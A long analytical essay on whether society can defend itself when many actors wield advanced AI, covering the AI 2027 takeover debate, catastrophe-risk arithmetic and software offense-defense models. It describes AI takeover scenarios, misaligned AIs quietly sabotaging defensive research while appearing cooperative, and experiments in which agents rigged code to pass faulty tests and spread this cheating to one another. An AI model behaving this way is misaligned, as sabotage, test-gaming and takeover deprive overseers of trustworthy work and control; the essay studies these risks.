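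Dangers are hardest to foresee in fields that don't exist yet. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that its designers expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because a form of lithium they had assumed was inert took part in the reaction. Nielsen uses the test to show how outstanding scientists can miss a deadly possibility in something they built themselves. Scientists sometimes do foresee dangers, as when those who had been working towards "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be reversed copies of normal ones, recently warned that such organisms might evade immune systems and publicly gave up the work. But this was possible because the field was small, its members could all see the danger, and they weren't competing with an enemy.

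Since nobody could prepare for every possible weapon, Herd thinks people would have to stop attackers from developing them, which would take surveillance so thorough that it would concentrate power again.

### Striking first

Herd had already made the case for the last step in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024). He supposes that AIs obey their owners and that more and more people own one that can improve itself. Sooner or later, he argues, somebody will tell an AI to hide, gain strength and take over. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, the game that leads Hobbes's two rivals to strike each other, but with a growing number of players and only one round. In a game with many rounds, a player who strikes can expect the others to strike back later, but here the winner prevents them from doing so.

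One commenter pointed out a contradiction. Herd also argues that whoever gets such an AI first will probably find it too difficult to stop everyone else from building one, but an attacker can't win for good without doing that. The commenter asked why the first owner couldn't do it if a later attacker could. Herd answered that it may be possible but bloody, so decent people might keep putting it off until the worst person does it. This makes his position consistent but weakens the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. If attacking is bloody and might fail, many owners will do better by holding back, and the danger comes mainly from the reckless ones.

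Liron Shapira (2026), who hosts a debate show about AI risk, gives a reason why cautious owners might attack too. Suppose many powers have nuclear weapons and one of them is about to finish a missile shield. The others have a last chance to bomb it before it can bomb them safely. Building a defence can therefore provoke the attack it was meant to stop. This applies mainly to defences that would let their owner attack others without fear of reprisal, which a hospital's software updates would not do.

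Shapira argued that AI would probably drive humanity extinct even if every AI obeyed its owner. One challenger replied that large, stable institutions will hold most of whatever resource makes AI powerful, as they do with other resources, so rogue groups might kill huge numbers of people but probably not everyone. Shapira conceded that the rival AIs might negotiate peace if all of them were intelligent enough to foresee a ruinous war, but he doesn't expect all of them to become that intelligent before a war starts.

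### Good AIs against bad ones

If many people have powerful AI, most of them will presumably use it to protect themselves. For several reasons, this might not be enough.

One reason critics give is that defenders have to obey the law. Suppose a hospital's AI traces an attack to a computer that belongs to a dentist in another country. The attackers' AI broke into that computer without permission, but the hospital's AI needs the dentist's permission or help from the local police. By the time it has either, the attackers may have moved on. Existential Risks Observatory notes that staying within the law also brings defenders benefits, including money, staff, public credibility and cooperation from the authorities, but it doesn't establish which side has the advantage overall.

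Legislators could give defensive AIs more freedom, but then the public would have to trust those AIs. The more powerful such an AI is, the more damage it could do if it were misaligned or the wrong person controlled it.

Defenders also have to move first, because a vaccine or a software update helps only people who already have it when the attack comes. In a 2022 essay, *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reached conclusions similar to Herd's. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as people can.) By Herd's account, Byrnes concentrates on the period before society has fully hardened its networks, when a misaligned AI might try to set off a full nuclear war. Herd finds this less likely. He expects that developers will get AI to follow instructions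 and that the first people who control it will avoid apocalyptic attacks. He worries more about what happens after AI spreads to other people.

### The argument over AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and Lifland, 2025) describes a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Despite the title, the writers' own median dates for its arrival ranged from 2028 to 2035. In one of the scenario's two endings, an American company called OpenBrain races a Chinese rival, DeepCent, and wrongly believes that it has solved the alignment problem. An AI called Consensus-1 takes control of the world. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with engineered diseases, and drones hunt down the survivors.

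Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objected that the scenario makes the leading AI almost all-powerful but leaves everyone else's defences roughly where they are, even though it also has doctors curing cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the fields with factories by 2030, Buterin argued, the second-strongest can put air filters and sensors in buildings. These defences wouldn't have to save everyone, because an AI already in a strong position might not attack if the attack had a good chance of partly failing.

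Buterin said that defences good enough to protect more than a few hobbyists would depend on three preconditions:

- Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and they are not all puppets of Consensus-1.
- Consensus-1 cannot immediately hack and disable the defences of every other country or city.
- Consensus-1 does not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

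On the first, he thought governments might all come to depend on one supplier, such as the data company Palantir, or might instead insist on local and open-source technology. He was optimistic about the second, because software developers could use the same AI as attackers to find flaws in their code before releasing it. For the third, he wanted more independent sources of information, and personal AIs that warn their users when someone is manipulating them. In a short crisis it might be enough for politicians, civil servants and some programmers to have such AIs.

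All three preconditions require independence as well as strength. A country with a hundred local police forces doesn't really meet the first precondition if they all use the same company's AI.

Kokotajlo reposted Buterin's essay the next day and commented that he saw no contradiction in the scenario. As he imagined it, the leading companies absorb or crush their competitors, so their misaligned AIs develop nearly all of the new technology and no second-strongest AI is left on humanity's side to install the air filters. He agreed that Buterin's preconditions could prevent a sudden, total victory, but he thought Consensus-1 would still win the war that followed. Even if nobody could hack France's power grid, France would have to defeat an army of robots built in both the United States and China.

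Kokotajlo then challenged Buterin to write a rival scenario. He asked for a page on defensive technologies that people could start on now, a page on when events depart from *AI 2027*, and up to three pages on how the misaligned AIs fail to take over, with the story running to about 2035. He predicted that Buterin would get stuck on details such as who builds the AIs that warn people about manipulation. He thought nobody would be able to build them before 2028, and that by then OpenBrain's AI might already be working against anyone who tried.

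Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, questioned the expectation that defensive AI will stay ahead, though he had not yet read Buterin's essay. He asked where the AI is that can talk people out of psychosis brought on by AI, and why nobody built it beforehand. He added that even the Covid pandemic had not led to a shutdown of research that makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, let alone to massive investment in defences.

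These examples show that people often fail to build defences in time, not that the defences are impossible. Nielsen has a plausible explanation. Companies provide safety when their customers quickly notice its absence. Airline deaths per passenger, for example, have fallen roughly fiftyfold in fifty years. Companies do much less about harm that appears late or falls on other people, such as the harm from asbestos and air pollution.

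Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, asked who would design the defences. In the scenario, the best AIs all belong to one coalition, and any vaccine or security software would have to come from them. They could fail to invent a defence that threatened their plans, or produce a bad version of it. Demski thought Buterin's hopes required a much more multipolar world. He wasn't sure that even hundreds of AI companies would provide one, since they would all train their AIs with similar methods on similar data.

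Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, thought that such sabotage would be risky for the AIs. OpenBrain's staff could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, and separately ask human experts for 50. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, the staff would have some evidence that it was holding back, and could train it not to. Kokotajlo replied that the AI could fund all sorts of defensive projects to look cooperative, but leave out the ones that would work. Some staff would find this suspicious, but too few to force a shutdown. He compared this to OpenAI, which he said does little to develop rules that would limit its own power, while the public can't agree on whether that is sinister.

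Lukas Finnveden objected to the comparison because a company has much more control over its AI than the public has over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted that a company whose staff all distrusted their AI would be in a different position. He had been imagining leaders who trusted it and a few worried junior employees. Davidson thought a real company was unlikely to make the effort he described. His test also works only while human experts can still come up with ideas the AI should have had, so it would become less useful as the AI pulled further ahead of them.

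Like Brin, Davidson hoped that a reward might lead one misaligned AI to report the others. He argued that humans can back their promises with laws and courts, whereas AIs plotting to break the law can't, and might turn on each other as revolutionaries often do. Finnveden thought that humans probably wouldn't offer enough, even if a generous offer would save them. Davidson granted that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to make useful deals, and that humans might well not be. But he pointed out that a few people could make an offer without all of humanity agreeing to it.

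Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin that it is a mistake to treat one dominant, well-aligned AI as the only way forward, and said he would prefer international regulation. They mainly disagree about whether anyone else will have a trustworthy AI that is nearly as capable when a dangerous AI appears. Kokotajlo thinks that making an AI trustworthy will set a company back more than three months in the race. Davidson was less worried about such a delay. He took Buterin's argument as a reason not to merge all the leading companies into one project, since a single company with a trustworthy AI might decide the outcome.

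### Which criticisms apply now

Much of this doesn't apply to the agents that people use in 2026. Herd's argument about striking first requires an AI that can rapidly improve itself or invent decisive new weapons, and METR thought it unlikely that even one of the leading models could fully automate AI research. Demski's objection requires AIs that deliberately sabotage their work to help one another, but Barak judges that today's models generally don't pursue hidden goals.

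Other criticisms already apply. Defenders have to obey the law whatever kind of AI they use, and companies neglect harms that fall on other people. Models trained in similar ways may also share a weakness even if they aren't colluding, so a hospital that uses one model to check another may be less safe than its staff think.

Herd thinks today's open-weight models probably make the world safer, and he would like AI to be widely available right up to the point where it threatens humanity's existence. He exempts from his argument even models that are dangerous because they help with cyberattacks or engineered bioweapons. In the comments on the debate with cousin_it, a reader asked why anyone should accept open-weight models with superhuman skill at engineering pathogens. Herd said he would rather they didn't have that skill, but he thinks developers don't seem to be on track to remove some abilities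 from open models while keeping others. He does hope they will leave large amounts of dangerous material out of the training data.

Herd draws the line at threats to humanity's existence, but a robust society would have to draw it at much less severe harms. An epidemic that killed 50 million people would exceed almost any limit on losses that people would agree to, even though it would not end humanity or put anyone in charge of it. So the demand that defence hold in every field already matters for any agent that could help someone cause such an epidemic.

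### Who has to prove what

Herd and Kokotajlo both ask the optimists to explain in detail how defence would work, which is a fair request. Buterin calls his own arguments speculative, though he says the same about *AI 2027*. He contributed to Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out*, which presents two scenarios for others to criticise and stress-test, one for d/acc up to 2035 and one in which AI remains a tool. Kokotajlo's group has written its own hopeful scenario, Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes it as a wish list, in which America has some extra foresight and determination. Writing a scenario can reveal a missing step, as Kokotajlo expected it would for Buterin, but it can't show that any of the steps would work.

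The critics also make assumptions. Shapira is one of them, and several of his challengers complained that he had simply assumed a world of many powers, when one company might pull ahead and stop the rest. When asked how many powers he had in mind, he said at least five and perhaps 5,000. When asked whether a single winner was more likely, he said he hadn't thought about it and could go either way.

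The safety of a single ruler is no better established. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that AI systems loyal to one person could replace soldiers as well as civil servants. Herd says that we can't use history to predict how a large number of rivals with advanced AI would behave. By his own account, we can't use it to predict how a ruler with advanced AI would behave either. cousin_it is much more certain that such rulers would be dangerous than that a small group will ever get an overwhelming weapon, so he doesn't think the risk of such a weapon can justify accepting such a ruler. Herd answers that both warnings can be true, and defends a single ruler only as the less bad of two bad options.

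How much evidence someone needs therefore depends on what they claim or propose. Anyone who says that society is already robust needs strong evidence, and none of these writers provides it. Someone who wants to make society more robust needs much less, because better air filters and safer software are worth having even if they aren't enough. Someone who wants to give one ruler power over everyone needs to do more than point out that the alternative is unproven, since nobody could take that power back. A developer who wants to publish a model that might help someone start a pandemic should have to meet the same standard, because a published model can't be recalled either.

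## How does the danger change with the number of attackers?

A published model may reach millions of people, nearly all of them harmless. The risk depends on how many people have the model and how likely each of them is to do something terrible with it. The simplest way to combine these two numbers is to assume that each person's chance of doing so is independent of everyone else's.

### One chance in a million, a million times

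Let p be the chance that one actor causes a catastrophe in a given year. (In the earlier test of robustness, p stood for the acceptable risk of failure.) The chance that this actor causes none is 1 − p. If N actors all have the same chance and none of them influences another, the chance that none causes a catastrophe is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance that at least one does is therefore:

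1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If p is one in a million, the risk is 0.1 per cent a year with 1,000 actors, 9.5 per cent with 100,000, and about 63 per cent with a million. Keeping the annual risk from a million actors to 1 per cent would require a p of about one in a hundred million. Even then, the cumulative risk would reach nearly 10 per cent over ten years and 63 per cent over a century.

When p is small, the formula is very close to 1 − e⁻ᴺᵖ, where Np is the average number of catastrophes per year. So an AI agent that makes each of its users ten times as dangerous raises the risk as much as one that gives ten times as many people the means to cause a catastrophe. While Np is far below 1, halving the number of actors roughly halves the risk. When Np is 10, the risk is 99.995 per cent, and removing half the actors only lowers it to 99.3 per cent.

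The same arithmetic applies to interception. If defenders stop 99 per cent of attacks and face 100 attempts, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one gets through. To cut that chance to 1 per cent, they would have to stop 99.99 per cent of attacks. The 100 attempts could come from 100 people, or from one person whose agents try 100 different things.

Layered defences help because the shares of attacks that get past each layer multiply. Three independent layers that each stop 90 per cent of attacks would cut the 63 per cent risk from a million actors to 0.1 per cent.

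### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". The world is in that condition today, because police cannot reliably stop people before they act, nobody can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom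 says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from household materials. Some people would use one even if they suffered greatly for it, and Bostrom calls them the apocalyptic residual. He thinks it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. A weapon that is harder to make could also threaten civilisation if it is destructive enough. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five could make a disease that kills billions with a year's work, Bostrom expects civilisation would probably be gone within a few years.

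Bostrom doubts that making people less murderous would help much. His threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of the population, or 1.2 billion out of 8 billion people. Reaching it would take 1,200 successful attackers if each killed a million people, or 12 if each killed 100 million. Reducing the number of people willing to attack from 8,000 to 4,000 would prevent neither outcome if all of them could get the weapon. It would help only if devastation took between 4,000 and 8,000 attackers. Since nobody knows how destructive a new weapon would be, Bostrom guesses that halving the number of willing attackers would lower the risk by about 5 or 10 per cent.

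In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković makes two additions to Bostrom's framework that cast doubt on its inputs. He argues that people's experiences push them into the residual, so it is not a fixed group. Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the residual, so p depends partly on how governments treat people. This is plausible, but a character in a novel can't show how large the effect is.

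Ćirković also objects that inventors don't draw blindly from the urn, because technologies build on one another. Researchers could therefore map them in advance and leave the black balls in the urn. Bostrom partly allows for this by saying that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour. The surprise at Castle Bravo suggests that any such map would contain mistakes.

### How long would civilisation last?

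In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos uses the same arithmetic to estimate how long civilisations survive. He writes E for the number of people, groups or states with the means to end civilisation, and P for the chance that each one uses it in a given year. The chance of surviving y years is then (1 − P)ᴱʸ, and a civilisation has an even chance of lasting about 0.7/(E × P) years.

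To gauge E, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of medical research. Between 2008 and 2015, about 1.56 million author names appeared on scientific articles about genetic techniques, and almost 180,000 of them appeared on five or more. Suppose new techniques gave just 10,000 people the means, and P were one in ten million. The median survival time would be about 700 years, with a 1 per cent chance of disaster within the first ten years. If all 180,000 had the means, the median would fall to about 39 years. If E instead started at 10,000 and grew by 2 per cent a year, the median would be about 135 years.

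These results depend on uncertain estimates of E and P. Someone who has written five papers on genetics can't necessarily build and deliver a weapon, and Sotos says that far fewer people engineer organisms. There is no data behind P. A tenfold error in either number changes the median tenfold. The basic model also holds both numbers constant and assumes that the weapon never fails. It accounts for defences only by reducing E, although Sotos doubts that defenders could counter every attack in time.

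How a model defines the end matters just as much. Sotos's model ends at the first attack. In an earlier model by J. Cooper, which Sotos generalises, each of 10 billion people has a one in ten million chance per year of releasing a disease that kills about half the population. The first year would bring about 1,000 attacks, yet extinction takes 8,000 years on average, only because a smaller population contains fewer attackers. If the population grew by 2 per cent a year, births would roughly balance the deaths from attacks once a few hundred thousand people were left.

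The failure to detect other civilisations is weak evidence about bioweapons, though Sotos suggests that short lifetimes could explain it. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) uses the same lack of detections to derive an upper limit of about 5,000 years on a civilisation's lifespan, but it does not model any cause of collapse, and the limit rises if intelligent life is rarer than the calculation assumes.

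Airline pilots provide a rough check on P, since they already have the means to kill everyone on board. Insurance Journal (2022) counted four suspected murder-suicides by pilots since 2013, with 554 deaths, including a recent case that investigators had not yet confirmed. If there were about 300,000 airline pilots over those nine years, that is roughly 1.5 cases per million pilots per year, in a profession that screens its members. A planned attack on civilisation is probably rarer, because a pilot can crash a plane in minutes, whereas someone who spends months on a weapon has time for second thoughts and may be caught. Even so, one in a million doesn't seem an absurd guess for people who already hold a weapon, and at that rate a million of them would be far too many.

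### Harms that add up

In all these calculations, one success is enough for a catastrophe, but fraud is different. Suppose 10,000 fraudsters each have a 10 per cent chance of stealing $1,000 from a bank this year. The expected loss is $1 million, and the actual loss will almost certainly be within $100,000 of that. One fraudster with a 10 per cent chance of stealing $10 million also costs the bank $1 million on average, but the bank will lose either nothing or the full $10 million. The bank can budget much more easily for the many small fraudsters.

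Even a predictable loss can be ruinous. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a little money but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He thinks that many people might take it to save less than 1 per cent of a year's income. Nobody in this example wants to hurt anyone, and no single person does much harm.

Where the single worst attack decides the outcome, large numbers of attackers are fatal unless each one's chance of success falls as fast as their number rises. Real attacks often lie between these extremes. Imagine that one attack in 100 kills more than 100 people, one in 10,000 kills more than 10,000, and one in a million kills more than a million. The worst of 100 attacks then has a 63 per cent chance of killing more than 100 people, and the worst of a million attacks has the same chance of killing more than a million. A country that had coped well with the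 first hundred attacks would have learned very little about how bad later ones could be. It could tolerate a million attackers only if something limited the harm any one of them could do.

### Good AIs are rare events too

The formula gives some hope when the rare event is a good one. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein imagine that each new superintelligent AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a friendly ruler. With ten AIs, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. With 100, it is practically certain that at least one is aligned, and the expected number is ten.

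The chance of at least one misaligned AI also rises, from 90 per cent with one AI to 99 per cent with two. More AIs therefore help if the good ones can protect people from the bad ones, but add to the danger if a single bad one can kill everybody regardless. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many AIs, partly because humans might keep some influence in a coalition, as small states do. They concede that humans could also die as bystanders in a long war between AIs, and that if such wars were likely enough, having only one AI might be safer.

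The 10 per cent might not stay fixed either. Asya Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, worries that a very large number of people may become able to build unsafe advanced AI before anyone can build a safe one. Each newcomer would then add only bad AIs. And if all developers use the same training method, the 10 per cent may be the chance that the method works. The AIs would then be either all good or all bad, so having a hundred of them would be no safer than having one.

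### When attackers are not independent

Attackers' chances of success are linked because they use the same models, buy the same tools and look for the same weak targets. This can make a society either safer or less safe.

Suppose 100 attackers each have a 1 per cent chance of beating a defence. If their chances are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one gets through, but more than five almost never do. If they all use one method, which the defence either stops or doesn't, there is only a 1 per cent chance that anyone gets through, but then all 100 do. The average number of successes is one in both cases. Society is much better off with attackers who share a method if they are trying to release a plague, because a single success is enough. It is much worse off if they are breaking into hospitals and the country can rebuild five hospitals at a time but not 100.

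Uncertainty about people's motives, which Sotos's model leaves out, has a similar effect. An average p of one in a million could mean a 10 per cent chance that everyone's p is ten in a million and a 90 per cent chance that it is zero. With a million actors, the risk in the coming year would then be 10 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if everyone's p were known to be one in a million.

Defenders share weaknesses too, so one cause can make many of them fail together, which engineers call a correlated failure. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten honest agents running on the same model forecast the answers to 50 questions. The correlation between their errors was about 0.68, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Under a standard formula, N agents are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1) × correlation) independent forecasters, which is about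 1.4 for these ten. The market of ten was right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for a single agent.

Buying models from different companies may not solve this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts on 568 questions by three companies' models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. These figures probably overstate the models' shared blind spots, because a surprising event makes even independent forecasters wrong in the same direction. Forecasting is also quite different from guarding a network. Still, a hospital that has three models check its security shouldn't multiply their failure rates together as if the failures were independent.

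Attackers also imitate one another. Bostrom expects that more people would think of using an easy weapon once somebody had used it. If each attack inspires r further attacks on average, and r is below 1, one original attack leads to a total of 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) attacks. That is two attacks if r is 0.5 and ten if r is 0.9. Once r reaches 1, attacks can keep multiplying until attackers run out of targets or somebody stops them.

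### Cheating that spreads between agents

There is now experimental evidence that AI agents imitate as well. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Sumer Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. An agent could honestly fail the test or report the fault, or it could cheat by rigging its code to pass, which the instructions forbade.

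Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier work, labelled as accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. A third of team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a single sentence telling them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

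Catching cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. They may have learned a method as well as a norm, since the rejected code still showed them how to pass the faulty test. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation. Of these agents, 70 per cent did so, compared with 32 per cent of agents who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the difference mostly disappeared.

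Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The cheating rate rose from 11 per cent in the next round to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the others 2 per cent. When honest agents posted warnings, the cheating rate was only 12 per cent after the same three rounds. Warnings worked best when they came early. In a separate experiment with teams, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning if the record already showed the cheat as accepted, but only 20 per cent did if the cheat had no label.

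The results varied widely between models. Most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. All the agents in the large networks followed the rule on a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and rigging a programming test is very different from attacking a hospital. But the experiments show that a lone agent's cheating rate can be a very poor guide to a group's, so a p measured on single agents can't simply go into the formula.

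Similar cases have occurred outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a system that automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library. One agent got false proofs accepted, and others found them while looking for good techniques. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that used exploits suggested by other agents on a message board. It cautions that agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, some of the agents that seemed to be imitating others were already misbehaving when they found the board.

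### Safety in numbers for offenders

Attackers can help one another without copying anyone, because they divide the attention of the same police. Mark Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, explains that when crimes become common, they overwhelm the system that punishes them, so each offender runs less risk, which encourages more crime. Kleiman's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), which summarises a paper by Kleiman and Beau Kilmer, compares this to a classroom. A teacher can deal with one boy who throws a spitball in a calm class, but he gets away with it in a rowdy class because the teacher is busy breaking up a fight. The same children with the same teacher can settle into either state.

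In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 people can each commit one fraud a month for a profit of $100. The penalty is $500, and the police can punish at most 50 frauds a month. If only one person commits fraud, they are certain to be punished, so they lose money. If all 1,000 do it, each has a 5 per cent chance of being punished, so the average penalty is only $25 and fraud is well worth it. No fraud and 1,000 frauds a month are both equilibria, meaning that nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone. The tipping point is 250 frauds a month, where the average penalty equals the $100 profit.

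AI agents could push a city past that point without any new criminals. If 200 people each commit one fraud in a month, they face an average penalty of $125 per fraud and will tend to give up. If their agents let each of them commit two, there are 400 frauds, the average penalty falls to $62.50 per fraud, and more people join in.

Bringing fraud back down is harder. Once all 1,000 people are committing fraud, the police must be able to punish more than 200 a month before honesty becomes the better choice. But they need that capacity only until the frauds fall below 250, when the original capacity of 50 a month is enough again. A temporary increase in enforcement can therefore have a lasting effect, and stronger enforcement can eventually lead to fewer punishments. For the same reason, Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman (2016) argue in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*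 that enforcement achieves more before an illegal market has grown.

Kleiman also describes a way to deter offenders without adding police. Al and Bob must each obey a rule that costs $10 to follow, and the penalty for breaking it is $15, but the authorities can punish only one person at a time. If both break the rule, each expects to pay $7.50, so both break it. Now the authorities announce that if both offend, they will punish Al. Al obeys, which leaves Bob certain to be punished if he offends, so Bob obeys too and nobody is punished. In principle, this works for any number of people if the authorities announce the order in which they will punish offenders. *Insurance Fraud in Korea, Its Seriousness, and Policy Implications* recommends a version of this for insurance fraud, with warnings followed by swift action against a few offenders.

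Kleiman cites a probation programme called HOPE and a crackdown on drug dealing in High Point as signs that this can work in practice. But Pamela Lattimore and colleagues reported in 2016 that programmes similar to HOPE at four other American sites did no better overall than ordinary probation. AI agents add another difficulty, because the police can't put someone at the top of a list if they don't know who is running the agents.

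Priority lists also don't deter people who don't mind being punished, including Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. To stop them, the police have to find the plot, and thousands of ordinary frauds would leave fewer investigators free to look for it.

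## Can computer systems be defended when every attacker has AI agents?

Police who are short of investigators will miss many attackers, so much depends on whether defenders can block attacks without knowing who is behind them. Software looks like the most promising place to do this because its flaws can be corrected. Once the developer has fixed a flaw and every user has installed the fix, attackers can no longer exploit it, however many agents they have.

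### Why defenders could win in the long run

Developers see their code before anyone else does, so they can search it for flaws before release. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), by Benjamin Murphy of Harvard Law School and the independent researcher Twm Stone, describes an example. Google used AI to find a flaw that human reviewers had missed in a new version of SQLite, a widely used database program. The developers repaired it before that version came out.

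Searching and testing can't cover everything, though. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, and a computer testing a billion pairs a second would need 585 years to try them all. Formal verification instead uses a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that the code meets its specification for every input. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof took roughly 20 person-years for only about 8,700 lines of code. AI that writes proofs could greatly reduce this work. But a proof shows only that the code meets its specification, which may itself be unsafe. If a hospital specifies that every doctor may open every patient's file, a thief with one doctor's password can open every file, even if the program is perfectly verified.

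Isolation limits what an attacker gains from the flaws that remain. If a hospital keeps a million patient records on one network, a single break-in exposes them all. If it divides them equally among 20 sections that each require a separate break-in, one success exposes 50,000. An attacker with a 10 per cent chance against each section would get into two on average, and into all 20 about once in 10²⁰ attempts. These odds apply only if the sections don't share a flaw or an administrator's password.

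In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak blames today's weak software largely on incentives. Customers pay for new features, but a flaw costs its developer nothing until somebody exploits it, and even then others often bear the cost. His counterexample is TeX, Donald Knuth's typesetting program. Knuth stopped adding features around 1990 and has only fixed bugs since, and TeX now has almost none. Few companies could afford to do the same. Barak expects that once AI makes code almost free to write, developers will no longer have to choose between features and repairs. He admits that people can trick AI systems too, but different tricks work on them than on humans, so a person and an AI together may be harder to fool than either alone.

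Vitalik Buterin is more optimistic still, calling the "endgame" of cybersecurity very favourable to defence. Part of his evidence is a decline in errors per thousand lines of the most carefully written code, but he took this trend from a survey compiled by an AI tool, so it deserves limited weight. He still expects some flaws to survive, partly because human intentions are complicated, so a program can do exactly what its developers wrote without doing what they meant. He also expects flaws to remain where security matters less, because companies there will use cheap code to build more products rather than safer ones.

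Buterin thinks neither reason applies to the systems that keep people alive. That is plausible if he means what developers could achieve, but many hospitals run old software today, so people evidently do economise on such systems. He also wants hardware that its owners can verify, because flawless software gives no protection if somebody has tampered with the chip it runs on.

### A finite stock of flaws

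If AI helps both sides look for flaws, it isn't obvious which side gains. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, offer a simple model. A system has N flaws. The defender finds D of them at random and the attacker finds A, also at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, and on average the number of these is:

A × (N − D) / N

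The table shows what happens with 100 flaws when both sides search equally hard.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws the attacker has | Flaws the attacker must find to get one usable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | impossible |

When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both helps the attacker. Once each side finds more than half the flaws, their discoveries overlap so much that further searching shrinks the attacker's supply, eventually to zero. The security researcher Eric Rescorla once argued that defenders gain little by looking for flaws, because attackers seldom find the same ones. His argument fits the first row, where the defender's ten discoveries include only one of the attacker's, but not the last two rows. In this model, better AI has the same effect as more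 effort on both sides, so it could make systems less safe for some years and then much safer.

The model has only one attacker. With many, the last few flaws the defender has missed matter much more. Suppose the defender has found 90 of the 100 flaws, and each attacker independently finds ten of the 100. A single attacker knows one of the remaining ten flaws on average. Ten attackers know about 6.5 between them, and a hundred attackers know practically all ten. If the defender has found all 100, even a hundred attackers can't find one the defender missed.

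Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that nobody adds new flaws during the search, but developers add them all the time. If they add 20 a month and defenders remove half of all the flaws each month, the number left after each clean-up settles at 20. If defenders remove 90 per cent, it settles at about two. So defenders can get close to zero, but only if they search faster than developers make mistakes. Defenders also benefit if both sides use similar AI, because the attacker then tends to find flaws that the defender has already found.

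More investment doesn't favour the defender in every field. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of missile defence. If each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of stopping its missile, ten interceptors will let through about three of ten missiles, and 100 will let through about 30 of 100. Software is different because a developer can in principle fix every vulnerability in a program, while a ship can't launch enough interceptors to guarantee that it stops every missile. Tricking employees may be more like the missile case, since a hospital can't make its staff permanently immune to deception. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave that case for later research.

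The model also treats a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender finds it. In reality, someone has to write a fix, and then every user has to install it.

### The organisations that lag

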